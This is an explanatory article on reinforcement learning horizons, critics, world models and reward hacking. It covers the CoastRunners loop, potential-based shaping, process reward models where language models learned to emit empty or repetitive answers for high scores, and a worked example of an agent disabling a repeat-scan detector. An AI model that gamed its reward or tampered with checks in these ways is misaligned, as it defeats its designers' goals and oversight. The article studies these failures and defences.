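# Judging an agent's actions by their long-term consequences to prevent reward hacking

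## What does it mean to judge an action by its long-term consequences?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. The program's designers choose the reward, which rarely captures everything they care about. As a result, the program can learn actions that score well immediately but do damage later. Researchers have proposed several remedies that predict what an action will lead to and take that prediction into account when judging whether the action is good.

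Judging an action by its long-term consequences can mean extending how far ahead the agent looks, or changing the standard used to judge the predicted future. These changes have very different effects when the reward is faulty, and most disagreements about look-ahead depend on which of them a given method makes.

### States, rewards and horizons

The agent is the learner, and the environment is everything outside it. Sutton and Barto, in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe the interaction between them as a loop. At each time step, the agent receives a representation of the environment's state and selects an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. The agent selects actions according to its policy, which gives the probability of each possible action in each state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, starts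 from the more general case in which the agent receives only an observation, such as a camera image of a room, and has to infer the room's state from it.

The agent learns to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

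where r₁ is the reward that follows the action directly. At γ = 0 only r₁ counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent myopic; as γ approaches 1 the agent becomes more farsighted. Take a reward of 1 at every step, for ever. At γ = 0.9 the return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

The same fraction, 1/(1 − γ), roughly measures a discounted agent's effective horizon, which is how many steps ahead it takes into account. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026) calls this a common rule of thumb and calculates a horizon of about 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Steps beyond the horizon still carry weight. At γ = 0.9, the horizon is 10 steps, but roughly 35% of the total weight lies beyond it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter definition, the number of steps needed to cover all but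 a chosen share of the total weight. If that share is 5%, the horizon is 29 steps at γ = 0.9 and 299 at γ = 0.99.

Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 immediately and a penalty of 10 thirty steps later. At γ = 0.9, the discounted penalty is about 0.4, so the action still looks worth taking. At γ = 0.99, it is about 7.4, and the action no longer looks worth taking. This is the simplest sense in which looking ahead can prevent harm, but it works only because the reward includes the penalty. If the reward left out the harm, no choice of γ would account for it.

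Looking further ahead also makes learning harder. The discount factor γ sets the horizon in steps, so the time it covers depends on how often the agent acts. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is ten seconds for an agent that acts ten times a second and more than three months for one that acts once a day. To cover a long stretch of time in short steps, an agent needs a horizon of many steps, and many more actions could then have contributed to a reward when it arrives. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* points out this difficulty for an engine controller that has to act very often.

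### Values and world models

Most reinforcement learning systems learn a value function rather than adding up future rewards again for every decision. A value function estimates the return an agent can expect from a state, or from taking a particular action in that state, if it follows a given policy from then on. In many designs, a separate learned component called the critic supplies these estimates to the component that chooses actions.

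An example from Sutton and Barto shows how value can differ from immediate reward. An agent moves at random over a five-by-five grid and loses a point whenever it bumps into the edge. Any move from one special cell gives a reward of 10 and puts the agent at the bottom of the grid, where it will probably bump into the edge. Any move from another gives a reward of 5 and puts the agent somewhere safer. At γ = 0.9, the landing cell at the bottom has a value of −1.3, so the first special cell has a value of 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3), or about 8.8, which is less than its immediate reward. The second has a value of 5.3, slightly more than its immediate reward. This calculation uses the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Applying the equation repeatedly links later consequences, one step at a time, back to the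 action that caused them.

In the standard form that *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) gives, a world model takes the current state and an action and returns the next state or a sequence of later states. It can therefore predict the results of actions that nobody has taken, such as what would happen if the robot turned left instead of right. Some world models also return a predicted reward, as in the definition that *World Models* (2026) adopts.

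A critic returns a number, while a world model returns a predicted situation that still has to be judged. For example, a world model can correctly predict that a kitchen will flood without rating whether that is good or bad. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) separates prediction from evaluation in a language-model agent that works through household and science tasks in text. The agent's model proposes several candidate actions. If at least two of them differ, a world model predicts the next observation for each, and the method assembles the resulting state and estimates its value. The forecast may be wrong, or the score may be wrong even when the forecast is right.

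Usage in the field is looser than this. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, also covers value and critic models, but only when they evaluate predicted transitions, imagined sequences of events or the model's uncertainty, not when they score the current observation alone. The narrower usage is more helpful here because a predicted state can be given to a different judge, such as a person or a rule that checks for some forbidden feature. A value estimate reduces the future to one number under one particular reward, and nobody can tell from the figure 8.8 which events it stands for. The same caution applies to a world model that predicts rewards, because it forecasts the reward signal it learned from and misses whatever that signal leaves out.

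### When the reward is only a proxy

The true reward is the one that would express what the designers want. The agent usually has no access to it and learns instead from a proxy reward, a signal that approximates the true one. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the return under the proxy while lowering it under the true reward.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrated reward hacking in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can switch off its own vision. If it is rewarded for each mess it cleans up, it can make messes to clean. If its designers notice that good cleaning goes along with heavy use of bleach and reward it for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. They traced such failures to general causes, including sensors that show only part of the world and correlations that break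 down under strong optimisation. They expected the problem to grow worse with agents that act over longer timescales.

A formal definition came later, from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

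J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and the true reward are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order. Otherwise they are unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

Their example is again a cleaning robot, in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. Suppose the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. Cleaning just the attic then scores 1 under the proxy, and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, while the true rewards are 1 and 2. The proxy is hackable because it reverses the true order of these two plans. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. It gives the same score to some plans whose true rewards differ, but it never reverses the order of any two plans.

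That second result holds only because the robot has eight possible plans, each of which either cleans a given room or leaves it. The guarantee fails if the robot can act at random. For example, a robot that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, averages 0.5 under both rewards. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the two rewards rank these robots in opposite orders.

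Skalse and colleagues proved that, on many sets of policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. The theorem applies to any set that contains an "open set", which roughly means that somewhere in the set one can nudge all the action probabilities a little in any direction without leaving it. The set of all policies that can choose between actions at random meets this condition. On that set, a proxy is therefore hackable whenever its ranking differs from the true one and neither reward is trivial.

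The proof is simplest for policies that can remember their past. Suppose two non-trivial rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders. Then some policy is best under both rewards, and some policy is worst under both. We can mix these two policies by tossing a weighted coin at the start, then following the best policy throughout with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the mixture improves steadily under both rewards. Any other policy is exactly as good as some mixture under each reward. Suppose the matching mixture has λ = 0.4 under the first reward and λ = 0.6 under the second. Then the mixture with λ = 0.5 is better than the policy under the first reward and worse under the second, which contradicts the assumption. So the two values of λ must be equal for every policy, and the two rewards produce the same ranking. For policies without memory, the proof instead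 uses the fact that expected return is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state.

Ignoring bad policies, which a competent learner would never settle on, does not avoid the impossibility result, because the policies within any fixed margin of the best score still contain an open set. So do the nearly deterministic policies. For finite sets of policies, however, a non-trivial unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists, given a mild condition. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects that condition while proving an analogous impossibility theorem for world models.

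Skalse and colleagues concede that this definition of hackability is strict. It counts any disagreement between the proxy and the true reward about which of two policies is better, even if no learning process would ever find either policy. It also counts harmless disagreements, such as when a dishwashing robot that happened to solve climate change scores badly on dishes but very well on the true reward. A hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that hackability does not establish whether the trained policy will do well or badly. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict test in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. They consider only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and call such a proxy hackable if the policy that maximises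 it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to what an engineer would want to know, which is whether optimising the proxy made things worse.

The theorem applies however far ahead an agent looks, because J₁ and J₂ are expected returns, which already include later events at their discounted weight. Even if the agent forecast perfectly and γ were arbitrarily close to 1, its proxy would be just as hackable. Short-sightedness is a separate defect, which a longer horizon can fix when the reward reflects the eventual harm.

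### Rewarding the anticipated state

Amodei and colleagues listed "model lookahead" among ten preliminary ideas for preventing reward hacking. It addresses the extreme case in which the agent gains control of its reward function and replaces it with one that always gives the maximum reward. The original function can then no longer penalise the agent. An agent that maximises future reward signals has every incentive to make this replacement.

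An agent that plans with a world model considers which states a sequence of actions may lead to before it carries the sequence out. Its designers could base its reward on those anticipated states instead of the present one. When the agent considers a plan that would replace its reward function, the current function is still in place and can give the plan a negative reward based on its predicted outcome. Amodei and colleagues compare this to a person who would probably enjoy an addictive drug once they took it but does not want to become an addict.

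"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives look-ahead one short paragraph and reports no experiment on it. The idea rests on at least two assumptions. The world model has to predict that the agent will overwrite its reward function, which is hard if nothing like that has happened in training, and the present reward function has to score the predicted state badly. The robot that switches off its vision shows why the second assumption matters. If the present reward function evaluates predicted camera images and rewards the absence of visible mess, a forecast of darkness gets the maximum score, and look-ahead merely helps the robot find the switch sooner. If the function evaluates the predicted condition of the office, the same forecast scores badly, even though the robot looks equally far ahead.

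### Where the look-ahead can sit

The 2016 proposal makes the forecast part of the agent's own planning, but it could go elsewhere. We can illustrate this with the robot that earns reward for using bleach and is about to empty the bottle into the drain.

The agent's value function is the most familiar place to account for an action's long-term consequences. With a longer horizon or a better critic, the robot may learn that emptying the bottle today leaves it with no bleach, and so no reward, tomorrow. But the value function still estimates only the proxy reward, so a robot with an unlimited supply of bleach would keep pouring it.

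Designers can instead keep the task reward unchanged and subtract a penalty for predicted harm, such as the estimated damage to the water supply. The estimate must come from a source other than the proxy, which contains no information about water.

A third option is to screen the experiences the agent learns from. Before the robot updates its policy on a high-reward trip to the drain, a check predicts how the update would change the robot and rejects the experience if the result would be worse by the robot's current values.

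The overseer, the person or system that supplies the reward or approval, can also be the one who considers long-term consequences. The robot can then be entirely myopic, maximising only the approval for its next action, but the overseer has to predict where the bleach will end up.

Finally, developers can put the look-ahead in a run-time check called a predictive guardrail, which forecasts what a proposed action will lead to and warns about the action or blocks it. A guardrail requires no retraining, so developers can add one to an agent that somebody else built. However, it does not change the agent's policy, so the robot will still go to the drain whenever the forecast fails to predict the harm.

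## When does a longer horizon stop the exploit, and when does it strengthen it?

A longer horizon stops an exploit if the exploit eventually reduces the agent's reward. If the exploit keeps producing reward, a longer horizon leaves it in place, and can even make it worth an initial loss of reward that a short-sighted agent would refuse. Both results occur because a critic passes later rewards back to earlier actions.

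### How a critic learns about later events

In symbols, the Bellman equation behind the grid example is:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here V(s) is the value of the current state s, r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, and E is an average over everything that might happen next.

A critic starts with estimates that do not satisfy the equation, often zero for every state. Each time the agent moves from s to s′ and receives r, the critic calculates r + γV(s′), using its own current estimate for s′. It then moves V(s) part of the way towards the result:

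V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The critic uses one estimate to improve another, which researchers call bootstrapping, so it does not have to wait for the whole return.

Suppose a robot passes through states A, B and C in that order and loses 10 points on leaving C. All other rewards are 0, γ is 0.9, and α is 1, so each update fully replaces the old estimate. After the first run, the critic's estimate for C is −10. The estimates for A and B are still 0, because they were updated before the estimate for C changed. On the second run, the estimate for B becomes 0.9 × (−10) = −9, and on the third, the estimate for A becomes 0.9 × (−9) = −8.1. The penalty reaches one state further back with each run, so it would take about thirty runs to affect the estimate for a state thirty steps away. Many algorithms speed this up by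 adding up several real rewards before using an estimate.

Mistakes travel backwards by the same route. If the critic wrongly values C at +10, it will soon overvalue B and A as well.

### A shortcut that pays once and a shortcut that keeps paying

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends sorting parcels properly. It could instead push a heap of parcels through the scanner at once. That earns a reward of 3 immediately but permanently jams the scanner, so the robot earns nothing afterwards.

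Honest work has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and jamming the scanner has a return of 3. Honest work is better when 1/(1 − γ) > 3, or γ > 2/3. At γ = 0.5, honest work returns 2, so the robot jams the scanner, but at γ = 0.9 it returns 10, so the robot keeps sorting. The designers can prevent this exploit by raising γ above 2/3, without changing the reward.

Now suppose the scanner never jams, and the robot can keep waving the same parcel past it. Each step earns a proxy reward of 3 but a true reward of −1, because the unsorted parcels pile up. Honest work still earns 1 per step under both rewards.

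| γ | Honest work (proxy and true) | Jamming the scanner (proxy) | Re-scanning one parcel (proxy) | Re-scanning one parcel (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | −2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3 | 30 | −10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3 | 300 | −100 |

Re-scanning has a higher proxy return than honest work at every γ. Its lead is 2/(1 − γ), which is 4 at γ = 0.5 and 20 at γ = 0.9. Under the true reward, it trails honest work by the same amounts. A longer horizon can stop an exploit that arises because the agent gives later rewards too little weight, but here the reward itself is wrong, so a longer horizon widens the gap.

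The exploit's lead grows with the horizon partly because the returns from the exploit and from honest work grow at the same rate. A robot with a short horizon would already have chosen to re-scan. The horizon changes the robot's choice when the exploit requires an initial loss of reward. Suppose the robot first has to disable a device that detects repeated scans, and doing so reduces its reward by 10 at the first step. At γ = 0.5, the exploit is worth 6 − 10 = −4 against 2 for honest work, so the robot leaves the device alone. At γ = 0.9, the exploit is worth 30 − 10 = 20 against 10, so the robot disables the device. Its choice changes at γ = 0.8.

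The same arithmetic applies if the 10 is a penalty that the designers impose for tampering. A one-off penalty that deters a short-sighted agent can fail to deter a far-sighted one, whereas a penalty of more than 2 at every step would deter tampering at any γ. This is one argument for training agents to be short-sighted. Separately, developers shorten horizons because errors in a world model accumulate over the steps it predicts.

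### The boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a real agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, and found a repeating exploit. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing agents, assuming the score would reflect finishing the race.

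The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored 20% more than human players on average.

OpenAI reports that the loop scored higher than was possible by completing the course in the normal way. An agent with unlimited foresight and the same reward would therefore also have preferred the lagoon to the finishing line. The exploit requires some foresight, because the boat has to turn away from the targets and come back when they reappear. OpenAI does not report comparing different discount factors, so we cannot tell from this case how much the behaviour depended on the horizon.

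OpenAI's proposed remedies all change the reward or the source of the goal. The agent could imitate people playing the game, receive human feedback on its races, or use a reward inferred from many similar games. OpenAI warned that an inferred reward could also be wrong. An agent trained on games where driving off the road brings only a small penalty might treat it as minor in a setting where it matters much more.

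### Rewarding progress without paying for loops

Designers often add rewards along the way because the real goal is too distant for an agent to find by chance. This practice, called reward shaping, can create the same kind of loop. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a particular place. They rewarded it for making progress towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer.

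Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. The designer first chooses a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number, for example a higher number for states nearer the goal. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, this bonus is the change in potential. Let Φ be minus the distance to the goal in metres, and suppose the bicycle starts 10 metres away, rides 2 metres closer and comes back. The original kind of bonus gives 1 for each metre gained and nothing for metres lost, so every loop adds 2. The potential-based bonus gives 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0 for the same loop.

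With γ below 1, we have to look at the whole sum. Write s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on for the states the agent visits. The discounted extra rewards over T steps are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes and only the first and last terms are left. As T grows, γᵀ approaches zero and, provided that the potentials are bounded, the total approaches −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. If the bicycle starts 10 metres from the goal, it collects 10 in shaping reward whether it circles for ever or rides straight there, so the original reward for arriving decides which is better.

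Every policy gains the same constant, so the ranking of policies from a given starting point stays the same. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a partial converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a suboptimal policy look best unless the designer can assume more about the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the main result to Porteus (1975) and credit Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with extending it to potentials that change over time.

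For tasks that end, the potential of the final state must also be zero. Otherwise, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains and acts as a bonus for ending there. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for the software around a language-model agent, includes this condition in its version of the theorem. It also proves that bonuses for particular patterns of action can change the best policy. Its experiments set every potential to zero, so the controller is rewarded only for the quality of the finished task.

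DeepMind (2020) describes the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. A potential-based bonus for the boat's position along the course would have removed the net reward for circling in the lagoon. But potential-based shaping only preserves a goal already in the reward, so the designers would still have needed to add a reward for finishing the race.

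For the parcel-sorting robot, honest sorting and re-scanning begin in the same state, so any potential-based bonus adds the same −Φ(s₀) to both returns. At γ = 0.9, re-scanning is still ahead by 20. More generally, if a proxy reward and the true reward rank two policies in opposite orders, they still do so after shaping. Shaping therefore leaves the proxy exactly as hackable as before, in the sense defined by Skalse and colleagues.

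Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial value estimates include the potential. So the potential is a first guess about which states are promising. A good guess speeds up learning and a bad one slows it down, but experience with the underlying reward eventually overrides both.

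Recent systems still add bonuses without this structure. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies reward functions written by language models and acknowledges that they are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy. When a bonus is repeated at every step, an agent can score higher by prolonging the task. A bonus given once for reaching a milestone doesn't accumulate this way, but it can still change which course of action scores best.

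A language model can also raise its reward by repeating itself. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to write critiques and earned a process reward for matching critiques written by people. Late in training, it began to repeat identical critiques. Its responses became very long, and its process reward rose while its reward for reaching the right outcome fell. The researchers then instructed the judge to check for repeated arguments, which blocks that particular exploit. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, concludes more generally that each added shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit.

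### Scoring a solution by its weakest step

Language models usually write out their reasoning in steps when they solve math problems. A process reward model is a separate model that scores each step, while a verifiable reward is based only on whether the final answer is correct. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the problem plus the steps written so far, and the action is the next step.

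*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents process reward models as a direct application of potential-based shaping and lists them as harder to hack than rewards for the final answer. The 1999 guarantee covers step scores only if training uses them as potentials and rewards the agent for the differences between consecutive scores. Adding up the raw scores breaks that condition and gives more reward to solutions with more high-scoring steps.

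Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, identified this summation as the main cause of reward hacking with process reward models. The standard rule credits each step with the discounted sum of its own score and all later scores. Their alternative, which they call PURE, credits the step with the lowest of those scores. If step w has the lowest score in the whole solution, the return for step t is

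G = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and G = 0 if t > w

where r_t is the score of step t and n is the number of steps. Steps after the weakest one get 0 because they could not have raised the minimum.

Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.7. With γ = 1, the sums are 1.9, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.7, so even the faulty third step gets positive credit because a good step follows it. Under the minimum, the credits are −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0. Both rules look ahead to the end of the solution and use the same scores, differing only in how they combine those scores.

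The sum also grows with the number of steps. Ten steps that each score 0.9 have a sum of 9 but a minimum of 0.9. In a training example from Cheng and colleagues, a model wrote three steps of general planning and then made mistakes in the calculation. The sum gave the opening step a credit of 2.54 and the first incorrect step −1.07, which would teach the model to plan more and calculate less. A softened version of the minimum gave the same two steps −0.14 and −0.32, so it discouraged the whole failed attempt, and the first mistake most of all.

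To work with existing software, PURE multiplies each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest scores, then adds up the results as usual. As a temperature parameter approaches zero, the sum approaches the minimum score. PURE uses a temperature of 0.1.

For the experiments, they trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual reasoning steps as right or wrong. They then trained three Qwen2.5 language models on about 8,000 math problems. Some runs used only step scores, some used only a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, and some used step scores on every problem plus the final-answer reward on a tenth of them.

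With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, even in the runs that included the answer check. By step 80, the average score across five sets of test problems had dropped from 39.5 before training to about 30. With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps. The runs with step scores reached the same accuracy as the runs with answer checks in about 30% as many training steps.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Cheng and colleagues report average test scores of 49.3 with step scores alone, 48.3 with answer checks alone and 53.3 with the mixture. The first figure looks slightly too high, since the five results they list for it average 48.3, which would put step scores level with answer checks. Of the 5 points by which the mixture beats answer checks, 4.5 come from one test, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 against 60. The early collapse of the sum is stronger evidence for the minimum than these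 final scores are.

Using the minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In the run with step scores alone, answers suddenly got worse at training step 270 while the step scores rose. Cheng and colleagues saw this in all their experiments without answer checks, and the test scores they report come from the best checkpoint. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), credits the method with suppressing reward hacking, which is more than the training curves support.

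After the models began reward hacking, they wrote responses such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. A process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it can give a high score to an empty pleasantry that turns out to be the whole answer. Taking the minimum step score doesn't help here, because a response that attempts nothing contains no mistakes to penalize.

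The answer check could also be exploited. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a mixed run, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that the check still marked as correct. Training collapsed within five updates. Using a detector to give these solutions a reward of 0 helped little, because the model learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

### What later experiments found

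Several 2026 papers have tested or disputed using the minimum step score. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small language model on competition problems and rewarded each response with its lowest step score. This differs slightly from PURE, which assigns credit to each step separately. Within 100 training steps the reward reached its maximum of 1.0, and accuracy fell to 0%. The model had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and then stop.

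*Hindsight Memory-PRM* (2026) offers more favourable evidence from a different task, in which a language-model agent decides what to store in its memory. Its rule uses a minimum, so a memory operation's credit can never exceed its own score, and a high score later cannot make up for a poor one now. Training with the minimum gave better final results than training with the sum, even after the researchers scaled the two signals to the same average size. But they saw no divergence between scores and performance in the runs that used the sum, so the minimum did better for some reason other than preventing visible reward hacking.

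There is also a reasonable case for the sum. *VeriGate* (2026) argues that collapsing the step scores into one number for the whole solution makes training brittle, because a single biased score can distort the credit for every step. The minimum is especially vulnerable, since one unfairly low score decides the result. VeriGate instead keeps the scores separate and adds up the future ones, on the grounds that later steps provide evidence about whether an earlier step was useful, and it relies on a verifier to control when step scores count. The choice therefore depends partly on whether the process reward model's errors are mostly random mistakes, which a sum averages out, or undeserved high scores, which accumulate in a sum but not in a minimum.

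A third option, closer to the idea of Ng and colleagues, is to reward changes in a score. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) rewards each new piece of reasoning by how much it raises the estimated usefulness of the solution so far. Training improved more steadily than with ordinary step scores. The paper also reports reward hacking when training used process rewards alone, with rewards rising while final answers did not improve.

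Very short solutions are not always a sign of hacking. In *ExpRL* (2026), many responses contained one marked step or none after training with process rewards, much like the failures Cheng and colleagues describe. The paper traces most of the change to a length penalty. The number of steps stayed much more varied in a model trained without that penalty.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) came closest to a replication in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. They used the PURE code and the same three language models, ran each combination three times, and supplied their own process reward models. With the one trained on human labels from PRM800K, every language model eventually hacked the reward, in one case within 50 training steps. Adding answer checks on a tenth of the problems did not prevent this, and the smallest language model began hacking earlier with the checks than without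 them. This contradicts the remedy Cheng and colleagues recommended, although the two teams built their reward models differently.

The other process reward model learned from the probabilities that a language model assigned to each step being right or wrong, without human labels. Both models specialised in mathematics completed training on its step scores alone with no sign of hacking. The general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, hacked the reward at around training step 100 by writing one correct opening step and stopping. With the human-labelled reward model, it had produced almost nothing.

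Gadetsky and colleagues then tested whether this difference came from the labels or the training method. They trained a third reward model with the ordinary supervised method, but on labels from their unsupervised model. The nearly empty responses disappeared, but Qwen2.5-7B still exploited the reward by writing the entire solution as one long step. All three reward models applied the same minimum rule to the same future steps, and the form of the hack depended mainly on the labels used in training.

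## How can predicted harm be turned into a penalty?

Designers can change the reward's standard of judgement with new training labels, or they can keep the proxy reward and subtract a penalty for predicted harm. The penalty requires a definition of harm. If designers can name the harm, such as a robot falling over, they can write a test for it and apply the test to predicted states. For harms that nobody has listed, researchers have tried a more general measure, based on the idea that a harmful action usually changes what the agent can achieve afterwards.

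### A second critic for costs

The usual framework for harms that designers can name is the constrained Markov decision process. At every step the environment returns a cost as well as a reward, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises its expected return Jᴿ while keeping its expected discounted cost Jᶜ within a limit b:

maximise Jᴿ(π) subject to Jᶜ(π) ≤ b

A cost critic estimates the future cost of a state or an action. It learns through the same Bellman updates as an ordinary critic, with costs in place of rewards.

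Many algorithms enforce the limit with a Lagrangian multiplier λ (lambda), which acts as a price per unit of cost. The agent maximises

Jᴿ(π) − λ[Jᶜ(π) − b]

and the algorithm raises λ while the agent's cost is above b and lowers it when the cost is below. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 by driving through a crowded aisle, with an expected cost of 2, or 8 by driving through an empty one at no cost. At λ = 0.5 the crowded aisle is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the robot takes it. If b is 0.5, that is too much cost, so λ rises, and once λ passes 1 the robot prefers the empty aisle. If a flaw in the reward made the crowded aisle worth 100, λ would simply keep rising until it passed 46. A fixed penalty has no such adjustment, which is why a one-off charge of 10 failed to stop the far-sighted parcel-sorting robot from tampering.

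With b = 0.5, the best policy in this example still uses the crowded aisle a quarter of the time, because 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. *SB-TRPO* (2025) objects that any limit above zero permits some violations and builds in an arbitrary notion of "acceptable risk". It argues for a limit of exactly zero where a violation means a wrecked robot or a road accident. But *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) notes that as the limit approaches zero, Lagrangian methods often either exceed it or stay within it without completing the task.

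The critic predicts only the costs that the designers include in the cost function. The robot that waves one parcel past the scanner all day never collides with anything, so a critic trained on collisions would predict zero cost for it.

### Imagining an accident before it happens

A critic that learns only from experience must be trained on some accidents before it can predict them. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, use a world model to simulate some of that experience. In their example, a car approaching a pedestrian hasn't hit anyone yet but is going too fast to stop in time. They call this an irrecoverable state, one that is not itself a violation but from which every possible sequence of actions leads to one.

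The engineer only has to specify which states are violations, not which are irrecoverable. But Thomas and colleagues assume that once the agent enters an irrecoverable state, a violation follows within a fixed number of steps, H*. For the car, H* is at most the time it needs to stop, so a short forecast is enough.

They then change the task so that a violation becomes a trap. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there for ever and receives −C at every step. How large does C have to be? Suppose ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max. An agent that makes an unsafe move can collect at most r_max for H* steps before it falls into the trap. An agent that makes a safe move can stay safe for ever and collect at least r_min at each step. The worst safe outcome is better than the best unsafe one if

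C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

If rewards are between 0 and 1 and H* = 10, C only has to exceed about 0.106 at γ = 0.99, because the agent incurs it at every step and the discounted total is about 10.6. At γ = 0.5, C has to exceed 1,023, because the agent gives almost no weight to a crash ten steps away. A penalty on predicted harm therefore still depends on the horizon.

The argument holds for any reward within the stated range, so with a large enough C, even a badly flawed proxy cannot make a listed violation worthwhile. However, the algorithm estimates that range from the rewards it has observed so far. If an exploit earned far more reward than any of these, the penalty could be too small until the algorithm next updated C.

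This first result assumes that the agent knows exactly what each action does. To handle a learned world model, Thomas and colleagues have it return a set of possible next states, and they value each action by the worst state in its set. If the set always contains the true next state, these pessimistic values never exceed the true ones. The agent is then certain to choose a safe action whenever at least one action has a pessimistic value of r_min/(1 − γ) or more. Far from familiar states, the set may have to be so large that no action reaches that value.

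Their practical algorithm, SMBPO, repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores what happens.
2. The algorithm retrains several neural-network world models on all the stored data.
3. Starting from stored states, the models simulate ten steps of the current policy. The algorithm updates the critic and the policy on a mixture of 10% real and 90% simulated data.

Whenever a step ends in an unsafe state, the critic's estimate for that state is −C/(1 − γ), the discounted total of a penalty of C at every step forever. SMBPO keeps the rollouts short so that model errors build up less. It also averages over the models instead of taking the worst case, because Thomas and colleagues found the worst case too cautious for good exploration. The guarantee they proved therefore doesn't apply to the algorithm they tested.

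Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots: a hopper, a half-cheetah, an ant and a humanoid. A violation meant falling over or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. They removed the bonus for staying upright that three of these tasks normally include, so that the task reward would not already include the safety goal. Over five runs of each algorithm, SMBPO achieved similar or better returns than four safe-learning methods without world models, with far fewer violations. They report these results only in graphs. The same algorithm with C = 0 learned about as efficiently but had more violations. Raising C reduced violations and slowed learning.

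The comparison may overstate how much the world model contributed, because some of SMBPO's advantage could come from looking further ahead for the same violations. SMBPO simulated ten steps and used a discount factor of 0.99 throughout. The competing methods used discount factors of 0.5 or 0.6 for predicted risk, which give an effective horizon of two to two and a half steps, and no value above 0.7 was tried in tuning.

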